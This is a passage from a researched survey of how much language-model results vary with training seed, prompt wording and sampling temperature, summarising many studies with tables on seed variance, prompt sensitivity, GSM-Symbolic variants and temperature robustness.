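Most experiments with several seeds above 410 million parameters cover only one model size. For example, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing the starting parameters but keeping the data in the same order.

Scores on large benchmarks varied little. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions on how everyday situations continue, the mean was 70.1% and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the mean was 11.9% and the standard deviation was 1.1 points. Both standard deviations are averages over the whole of training. On the three benchmarks that Madaan and colleagues plotted over time, the spread between runs stayed roughly constant as scores rose with training.

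Experiments that change only the starting parameters probably understate the full effect of the seed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) makes this point about its own 7-billion-parameter models, which were all trained on the data in the same order because the software did not pass the seed to the data shuffler.

Smaller models can show wider gaps. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, changing only the seed can move benchmark accuracy by 2–4%, as much as many of the improvements that researchers report for new designs. Comparing this with the 7-billion-parameter results doesn't show that scale reduced the variation, because the gap between two runs can be several times the standard deviation, and the two experiments used different data and benchmarks.

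*BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, training BERT models of several sizes on descriptions of molecules, with five seeds per size. From the smallest size to the largest, the average loss on held-out data fell by a factor of 3.5, from 0.470 to 0.136, while its margin of error across seeds fell faster, by a factor of almost five, from 0.0053 to 0.0011. However, this measures only the spread in overall loss, and models trained with different seeds can have the same loss but disagree about individual molecules.

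Reusing data may work against this trend. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) trained models with 80 million parameters from five seeds and found that validation loss varied slightly more between seeds when the models saw the same data 32 times instead of once. This could matter to developers who run short of new text, although the models were very small.

### Abilities that only some runs learn

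Results from different runs don't always cluster closely around an average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data.

All the smallest models failed to handle longer numbers. Once the models had enough layers or width, some runs of the same size learned to do so and others did not. As size increased further, the share of successful runs grew gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size might see a sudden jump, because the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next size happened to succeed.

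If a share q of runs succeeds, and successful and failed runs differ in score by d, the variance between runs is roughly q(1 − q)d². Like the variance of a single pass-or-fail task, it rises until half the runs succeed and then falls. On the question-forming task, variation rose between three and six layers. Nearly all three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned depended on the seed.

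Zhao and colleagues also found that variation fell with scale in real language models. Training 80 large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took finished Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the last parameters with random numbers and trained them further on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. With 0.5 billion parameters, the 80 runs split between those that could answer in the multiple-choice format and those that scored near zero. With 1.5 billion parameters and the same mixture, every run scored at about the guessing level or above. The runs at each size shared most of their starting parameters, so the experiment may understate how much independent pretraining runs can differ.

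Across the 80 runs, performance on the multiple-choice questions split into separate groups, but training loss formed a single smooth cluster. The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, so the scoring rule alone did not produce them.

A large enough model may eventually learn every task in a fixed set, whatever its seed. But as models improve, people give them harder tasks, some of which only certain runs can learn. A benchmark average can hide these differences between runs. If 100 independent abilities each had a 50% chance of appearing in a given run, the standard deviation of the average would be only five percentage points, even though any two runs would differ on about half of the abilities.

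### Repeated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it on larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. The model is a mixture of experts with about 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion for each token. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

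The 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference between training methods that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, so they withdrew several earlier conclusions. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so part of its lower score may come from not following the format. It also scored only 36% on logic questions, while the others scored about 55%. All three runs reasoned in Greek at similar length, which shows that the seed can change one kind of behaviour and leave another almost unchanged.

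This result shows the risk of relying on a single run, but it provides little information about the effect of size because, with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Other fine-tuning experiments found smaller effects. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. Even so, the results from the original seed were misleading. More training examples appeared to cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.5% with that seed, but the average over three new seeds stayed at about 4% for every amount of data.

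Safety behaviour also depends on the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a harmfulness score after fine-tuning of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave the same safety training to models pretrained with different seeds. The correlation between the models' patterns of refusal was 0.78 at 150 million parameters, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at 1 billion, compared with about 0.98 when only the later training seed changed.

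The opposite was true of BERT, where fine-tuning seeds caused more variance than pretraining seeds. The measures and the training differed between the two cases, so neither stage is always the main source of variation.

Better training methods can reduce variation without a larger model. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that a new safety training method for a 1.7-billion-parameter model halved the effect of changing the prompt template, from 23.8 to 11.9 on the study's scale. The standard deviation across three seeds also fell, from 2.4 to 1.0.

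Reinforcement learning has looked fairly repeatable in at least one case. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) repeated a training run three times and fitted a curve to each to estimate the highest score that more training could reach. The estimates varied by at most ±0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score is an average over 1,000 mathematics problems, so the three models may still have solved different problems.

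### The rate that theory predicts

There is a theoretical reason to expect less variation in wider networks. A layer's width is the number of units in it, and each layer combines contributions from all the units in the previous layer. The average of w independent random contributions has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√w, so the effect of any particular random start shrinks as width increases.

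In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) worked out how much of this randomness remains after training. In a network with N parameters, the typical distance between one copy's output and the average over all copies falls as N^(−1/4). With a fixed number of layers, N grows roughly with the square of the width w, so this is the same 1/√w rule. The extra error from the randomness depends on the square of that distance, so it falls as N^(−1/2).

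*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of improvement variance-limited. It occurs when a network is already wide and something else, such as the amount of data, limits its performance. The extra loss then falls in proportion to 1/w, whatever the task. In resolution-limited improvement, by contrast, a larger model captures finer detail in the data, and the rate of improvement depends on the data.

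The exponents for language-model loss come from experiments. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that total loss fell roughly as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) separated out the part of the loss that no model can remove, and found that the part due to limited model size fell roughly as N^(−0.34). The table shows the effect each exponent would have if a model had ten times as many parameters.

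| Quantity | Exponent of N | Reduction for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of outputs across seeds | −0.25 | 1.8-fold |
| Variance of outputs across seeds | −0.5 | 3.2-fold |
| Total language-model loss | −0.076 | 1.2-fold |
| Loss due to limited model size | −0.34 | 2.2-fold |

On these figures, the variance between seeds should shrink faster than both the total loss and the part of the loss due to limited model size. The standard deviation should shrink faster than the total loss but more slowly than the part due to limited model size. As with pass-or-fail tasks, the answer depends on whether variation means the variance or the standard deviation.

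In a rough check against the BERT results, the theory predicts the general direction of change better than the size of each step. BERT Small has twice the width of BERT Mini and the same number of layers, so the standard deviation of its outputs should be about 1.4 times smaller. Copies disagree mainly on items where the model is close to undecided, and the number of such items should shrink by about the same factor. The pretraining variance of right-or-wrong answers should then fall from 0.017 to about 0.012, but it stayed at 0.017. From Mini to Large, where the width quadrupled, the variance fell by slightly more than the predicted factor of two, but the number of layers also rose sixfold.

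There are two good reasons not to extend these exponents to the largest models. The theory assumes that only width increases, whereas developers have increased width, depth and data together. For this reason, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the variance-limited case as having limited relevance, except where data runs short. The calculation by Geiger and colleagues also assumes that runs vary only slightly around an average network, so it doesn't describe runs that split into successes and failures, where no run is close to the average of the two groups.

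### The missing runs at frontier size

No developer appears to have published repeated pretraining runs of a frontier model. The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained are among the largest sets of repeated runs, but some downloadable models now have more than a hundred times as many parameters as each of them. The obvious reason is cost, which limits even much smaller studies. *SHARD* (2026), which studies safety training on models including two with 8 and 9 billion parameters, states that its compute budget did not allow retraining every model from several seeds. It instead samples repeated answers from the trained models, which measures a different kind of variation. Most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also come from a single trained model, because testing a model many times costs much less than retraining it.

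Measuring the spread of overall scores at frontier size would be extremely expensive. A developer would need about 18 runs at each of two sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting that the standard deviation had halved between them. Disagreement on individual questions is much cheaper to measure, because two runs and a few thousand questions give a useful estimate. But two runs would often miss occasional failures like those of the two unstable Pythia models. If one training run in five goes wrong, two runs will both look normal 64% of the time.

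## Variation between different wordings of the same request

Unlike the training seed, wording affects everyone who uses a finished model. Two colleagues will word the same request differently. A company that sends a model thousands of requests usually uses one template for them all, which a programmer may have chosen in a few minutes. If the choice of template changes the results, a benchmark score from a single template partly measures that template.

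### Three kinds of change

A change to a request preserves its meaning if a competent reader would give the same answer to both versions. Researchers have tested two kinds of change that meet this definition, new formats and new wordings, and a third that nearly meets it.

| Version | Request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Problem: Ana buys 4 notebooks at €3 each. How much does she pay? | €12 |
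| New format | PROBLEM - Ana buys 4 notebooks at €3 each. How much does she pay? | €12 |
| New wording | Problem: Notebooks cost €3 apiece and Ana gets 4. What is her bill? | €12 |
| New names and numbers | Problem: Omar buys 17 notebooks at €6 each. How much does he pay? | €102 |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem creates a different problem that needs the same steps. A model may multiply 4 by 3 correctly but get 17 times 6 wrong, so its score can change because the arithmetic is harder, even if irrelevant details have no effect on its answers.

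### Measuring sensitivity to wording

The simplest measure is the spread, the score with the best wording minus the score with the worst. Trying more wordings can widen the spread but never narrow it. A high average limits the spread. If a model averages 95% over 12 wordings, its failure rates add up to 60 percentage points, so the worst wording must score at least 40%. At an average of 99%, the worst wording must score at least 88%.

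The standard deviation across wordings uses all the scores and depends less on how many wordings are tested. It can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), where m is the mean score, so it is at most 50 points when the mean is 50% and about 10 points when the mean is 99%.

Both measures compare overall scores, so they miss changes that cancel out. If a model gets only the first of two questions right with one wording and only the second with another, it scores 50% both times. The spread and standard deviation are then zero, even though the result changed on both questions.

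Agreement measures avoid this by comparing results on each question. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes every pair of wordings of a question and calculates the share of pairs in which one wording gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. If a model is right under 11 of 12 wordings, this happens in 11 of the 66 pairs, for a score of 0.17. If it is right under nine, this happens in 27 pairs, for a score of 0.41.

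For a question with success rate p across wordings, this score averages 2p(1 − p), twice the variance of a single attempt. Over a whole benchmark with mean success rate m, it can't exceed about 2m(1 − m), which is 0.5 when m is 50%, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%.

This ceiling makes correlations between accuracy and consistency hard to interpret. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 12,000 instructions with 11 variants each and reports that instructions with higher mean scores had lower standard deviations, with a linear fit accounting for 70% of the variation. The paper calls this a scaling law, but it compares instructions, not model sizes. An upper limit on scores would produce some of this relationship by itself.

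### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces, separators and list labels. Its program, FormatSpread, generates equivalent formats, tries them on small batches of questions and concentrates on those that seem likely to score best or worst. On one stereotype classification task, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4% when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 83% without the colons.

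Larger models remained sensitive to prompt format. With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread across models and settings was 7.5 points, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a spread of up to 76 points. With 320 formats per task, the 70-billion-parameter version had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 88. Searching 320 formats finds more extreme results than searching ten, so the higher median doesn't show that the biggest model was the most sensitive. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of only 6.4 points over 320 formats. Sclar and colleagues scored it by matching text, which gave other models larger spreads, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain its lower figure.

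*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another early experiment, by Cao and colleagues in 2024, in which the larger model's scores varied slightly more between prompts. The standard deviation was 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one, although the mean also rose. The larger model scored 9% with its worst prompts and 55% with its best. When scores are this low, improvement can increase variation, just as a pass-or-fail task becomes less predictable when its success rate rises from 10% to 50%.

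*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examined how rewording instructions affected 20 models across 39 tasks, using about 5,000 instructions that people had checked. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" cut the average performance of a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 model by 28% but improved a 3-billion-parameter version by 46%. In one task, a model ranked first with one wording and ninth with another.

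They therefore recommend multi-prompt evaluation, in which researchers test each model on many wordings and report the score that suits the intended use. The average suits a developer who wants a generally robust model, while the best score suits one who will pick a single template and keep it. Someone with a strict reliability threshold would care more about the score on the worst wording, unless they can control how people phrase their requests.

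*ProSA* found mixed evidence that larger models are less sensitive to wording, although it is often cited as showing that they are. Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models with 12 prompts on four benchmarks. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was the least sensitive, but Qwen1.5 models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. The larger Qwen1.5 models became less sensitive than the small ones only when the prompt included several worked examples.

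Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more accurate on programming problems than the large Llama 3 model but about twice as sensitive to wording. Llama tended to fail hard problems under every wording, while GPT-4o often solved them under some wordings but not others.

### The same problem with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. This gave 50 sets of 100 problems that needed the same reasoning. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. New numbers caused more variation than new names, and most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as signs that the models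 match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally.

Variation of this size can arise by chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that a model with a fixed chance of success on each problem would also score differently on different sets of 100 problems. The observed ranges were generally no wider than would be expected from this effect. A model that always chooses the right steps but sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes would show the same pattern.

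The new numbers also made the arithmetic harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the total number of toys changed from 62 to a number between 100 and 500. The ICLR post estimates that the larger numbers in this template reduced one small model's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the original 25 models and found that only eight had a statistically significant change in accuracy on the new versions. The larger numbers could explain the change for four of those eight.

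The measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on whether a change really preserves a question's meaning. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses they considered irrelevant, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% to 63%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test in March 2026 with newly written clauses, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similarly large drops. The drops shrank to between zero and two points after a strict filter removed every clause that a sensible reader might have included in the calculation. Only 117 of 945 questions passed the filter, so most of the "irrelevant" clauses had arguably changed the problem.

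### Newer comparisons of model sizes

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 50 open models with five templates that differed only in minor formatting. Within each series of models, the larger ones were less sensitive to these differences. The same trend appeared on open-ended tasks with paraphrased instructions.

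Their measure breaks down a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "lay" with "eggs", and calculates how much these contributions change between templates. The scale runs from 0, for no change, to 2. The steadiest model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored 1.27, and the least steady, Mistral with 7 billion, scored 1.75. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions changed substantially. The measure therefore shows a trend in how models process a prompt, but doesn't measure how often an answer will change.

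In larger models, the variation contributed by a few words shrank most, while the variation that involves many words at once hardly shrank. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive to wording than ordinary models, even with a similar number of parameters in use. This affects comparisons by size, because a new model may be larger than its predecessor but also have a design that is more sensitive to wording.

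Results from questions about images are less consistent. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compares two model sizes from each of two families under different prompt formats. The variation in accuracy fell from 7.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 2.6 for the 32-billion-parameter version. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rose from 3.9 points for a smaller model to 5.9 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Accuracy still varied substantially for OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2 models.

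Model size also does not reliably predict how strongly a model responds to social cues, such as a hint about what the user believes. In *SyPS* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the least sensitive to these cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another in sensitivity. Social cues add information to a request, so adding them is different from rewording it.

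Much of the evidence on the newest frontier models mixes the effect of wording with other sources of variation. Examples include the four versions of each question in *Humanity's First Exam* and the reworded instructions in tests of agents.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Many of these experiments scored responses automatically, without checking what the answers meant. Likelihood scoring ignores any written answer and checks which option has the highest probability under the model. Text matching looks for an expected string, so it may reject "the second option" when the answer key lists "B". A new template can change how a model expresses an answer without changing the answer itself.

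In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points with likelihood scoring to 0.5 points with the judge. Rankings of the four open models also became much more stable. The judge made little difference on mathematics problems, where the text-matching software could already recognise equivalent expressions.

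The data from Sclar and colleagues support part of this objection. On their stereotype task, the format without colons scored 83% and the format with colons 4% under likelihood scoring. When they matched the start of the written answer instead, the format with colons scored higher, by 61% to 33%. Which format did better depended on the scoring method, but the gap was large under both.

Even when answers are judged by meaning, they vary more between templates than the small standard deviations suggest. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. This share was 12% for short factual questions and 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Overall scores stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.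 The models chose the most probable word at every step, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

The objection is therefore strong for benchmark averages and rankings, but much weaker when someone needs a particular answer to be right. Its strength also depends on whether a person or a program reads the answer. A person will understand "the second option", but a program that requires "B" may fail, and then the formatting error is a real failure of the system.

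Even good judges add some noise. Hua and colleagues had two models judge the ARC-Challenge answers. Under both judges, the failure rate fell about 4.5-fold from Llama 3.1, the least accurate model, to GPT-4.1-mini, the most accurate. The variance across templates fell 6.5-fold under the GPT judge but only 3.6-fold under the Gemini judge. Whether variation shrank faster than errors therefore depended on the choice of judge.

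### Comparing the fall in sensitivity with the rise in the mean

If larger models vary less than their higher scores would lead us to expect, the share of total variance that lies within questions should fall as model size increases.

*GSM-Symbolic* provides the results needed for this calculation when names and numbers change. Each of the 50 sets contains one version of each of the 100 problems, so multiplying the variance of the set scores by 100 gives the average variance within problems. The last two columns below are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The first shows the standard deviation expected from the mean if every problem were equally hard.

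| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation across sets | Standard deviation if all problems were equally hard | Share of variance within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 40.1% | 3.0 points | 4.9 points | 38% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 79.1% | 3.0 points | 4.1 points | 54% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 88.3% | 2.6 points | 3.2 points | 63% |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 2.9 points | 3.9 points | 55% |
| Phi-3 small | 83.7% | 2.7 points | 3.7 points | 51% |
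| Phi-3 medium | 82.5% | 2.9 points | 3.8 points | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 2.2 points | 72% |

From the smallest Gemma 2 model to the largest, the failure rate fell by a factor of five, but the variance within problems fell by a factor of only 1.4. If the share of the total variance that lies within problems had stayed constant, the higher mean would have reduced the variance within problems by a factor of 2.3. That share rose instead, as it did from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, though it hardly changed among the three Phi-3 models. A plausible reason for the rise is that small models fail many problems whatever numbers are used, while larger models can solve most problems but make occasional mistakes.

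With 50 sets, each standard deviation has a margin of error of about 20%, so the rise in the share is only suggestive. But the gap between the fivefold drop in failures and the much smaller drop in variance is too large to be due to chance.

*ProSA* reports enough detail on one benchmark, the programming problems in HumanEval, to estimate what share of the variance in each model's scores occurs between wordings of the same question. This share is the model's sensitivity score divided by its approximate maximum, 2m(1 − m), where m is the model's average score as a fraction.

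| Model | Mean score | Sensitivity score | Share of variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 54.7% | 0.10 | 20% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 70.8% | 0.07 | 17% |
| Qwen1.5, 72B | 57.9% | 0.15 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.14 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.15 | 46% |

Sensitivity to wording was about 30% lower in the larger Llama 3 model than in the smaller one. The higher mean score alone would have produced a fall of about 17%, so the larger model was slightly steadier than its score implied. This result is uncertain because the sensitivity scores are rounded to two decimal places and the benchmark has only 164 problems. Sensitivity still fell no faster than the failure rate, which dropped by 36%. Sensitivity varies much more between companies' models than between the two Llama sizes, so training methods may matter more than parameter count.

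Qin and colleagues, who study by far the most models, compare sensitivity with size but not with accuracy. Larger models could be less sensitive to wording at any given level of accuracy, or less sensitive only because they are more accurate. Distinguishing these explanations would require question-by-question results under many wordings for several sizes of model from one family, with a judge that scores answers by meaning.

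## Variation between repeated answers to the same prompt

Even when the wording stays exactly the same, run-to-run variation remains, mostly because the software draws each word of an answer at random.

### From scores to words

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries, and the software turns those scores into probabilities. If token i has the score yᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

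Pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(yⱼ/T) over all tokens j).

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that the word "temperature" comes from physics, where a hot system spreads over many energy states while a cold one stays near the lowest.

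Suppose only three words could come next in an answer to the car-wash question.

| Word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| walk | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| cycle | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so "drive" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "walk" to 7.4 times. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

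Variation also depends on the gaps between the scores. If "drive" and "walk" were the only options, a one-point lead for "drive" would leave "walk" with a 27% chance at temperature 1, and a four-point lead would leave it with 2%. A larger model could therefore vary less at the same temperature if its training had widened the gaps, but it would also give the wrong answer more consistently wherever the wrong word had the higher score.

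Even a low temperature makes repeated answers differ a great deal. *LLMorpheus* (2024) describes a tool that has a language model plant small bugs in a program to check whether the program's tests catch them. When a 34-billion-parameter model did this five times for one program at temperature zero, 97% of the bugs appeared in every run. That share fell to 19% at a temperature of 0.25 and to 0.4% at 1.0.

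However, answers with different text can still get the same mark. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models a multiple-choice exam and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. Results on individual questions can still change while the average stays steady, as they did with different prompt wordings.

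### Why answers still differ at temperature zero

Online services often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a blog post with the same title, gives an extreme example. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

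Rounding alone would produce the same error every time, so something must also change the order of the additions between runs. In the 2025 post, which Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the differences to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. The researchers rejected a common explanation, that the differences arise because parallel units in graphics chips can finish in an unpredictable order.

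These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. If the ranking of those two tokens flips, the model picks a different token, which becomes part of the text it uses to choose every later one. In Horace He's test, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters described the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

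Both birthplaces are correct, so this flip did no harm. In a mathematics problem, a changed word might start a different method and lead the model to a mistake it would otherwise have avoided. Longer reasoning gives flips more chances to occur. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, about 10% of 100-token answers would contain at least one flip, compared with 63% of 1,000-token answers. However, a model that reasons for longer may also notice and correct a mistake, so longer answers do not always reach less consistent conclusions.

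Software that groups the additions in the same way for every batch size removes the problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that identical runs then always matched but needed about 34% more computing.

### Whether larger models tolerate higher temperatures

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. For each model, they divided the difference between its best and worst scores across temperatures by its average score. The table shows the largest result in each size group.

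| Ability | 1–4 billion parameters | 6–13 billion | 40–80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Summarising | 154% | 89% | 4% |

Temperature affected the large models least on all six abilities. The comparison somewhat favours the large models, because the small group had five models and the large group had three, and the maximum of five numbers tends to be higher than the maximum of three. Dividing by the average score also makes weak models look more variable. On causal reasoning, however, the relative difference fell more than sevenfold from the small group to the large one, while the average score only doubled.

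Larger models also maintained their performance at higher temperatures on some tasks. In creative writing, small models declined markedly at a temperature of 1.0, while medium and large ones did so only at 1.7. The abstract makes the broader claim that the temperature at which performance changes sharply is higher for larger models. But the extended test, at temperatures up to 4, found no specific turning point for large models.

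A newer paper, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026), found no such pattern among smaller models. It tested 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of seven of them on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy at temperature 0.7 | Accuracy at temperature 1.3 |
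|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 40% | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 61% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 48% | 10% |
| Hermes 3 | 8 billion | 47% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 61% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 63% | 60% |

The smallest model stayed accurate, while Llama 3.1, which has almost five times as many parameters, lost most of its accuracy. Hermes 3 lost half as many points as Llama 3.1, though the two share a base model and differ only in their later training. Newer models weren't reliably better either. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, lost 29 points, while the older Qwen3 models lost almost none. Six of the 13 models lost at least 17 points between 0.7 and 1.3, though La Rosa judged that 12 of the 13 were stable up to 1.0.

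At temperature 1.3, the fragile models mostly failed by producing gibberish until they hit the length limit or by never stating an answer, rather than by reaching wrong conclusions. The temperature formula can produce such a sudden collapse. If a vocabulary has one sensible next token and 100,000 nonsensical ones, each scoring 20 points lower, the chance of drawing nonsense is 0.02% at temperature 1 and 2% at 1.3. A typical MMLU-Pro answer in this experiment was about 400 tokens long. At that length, 92% of answers would be free of nonsense at temperature 1, but fewer than one in 3,000 would be at 1.3.

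Many services guard against this with truncation, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw. On the fragile models, the best truncation method brought accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On the stable models, truncation brought no improvement at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The tests by Li and colleagues all used truncation, so the large models they tested might not tolerate such high temperatures without it.

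Raising the temperature may hurt a model's performance more when it reasons for longer. With its reasoning mode switched on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score fell from 56% to 46% as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. With the mode off, it fell by three points. This check used only 25 questions, and the reasoning mode caused no such loss on easier arithmetic problems.

Raising the temperature within the usual range seems to reduce larger models' performance only slightly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, using four models with 31 to 120 billion parameters. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model.

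The best temperature also depends on what a model has learned and how people use its answers. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025), which combined several answers to each question, the best temperature was lowest for an untuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, higher for a version trained to follow instructions, and highest for one trained on the task itself. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 reduced pass@100 for the largest of three models, which had 2.7 billion parameters, possibly because its outputs became too diverse. This suggests that larger models do not always tolerate more randomness.

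Together, these experiments suggest that models with 40 billion parameters or more stay accurate at higher temperatures than very small ones do, but that training matters more than size among models of up to 12 billion. However, the experiments measure changes in average accuracy, not how often a model changes its answer to the same question at a fixed temperature.

Many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature. The practical way to find out how much such a model's answers vary is to give it the same prompt several times.

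### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues released in November 2026, contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

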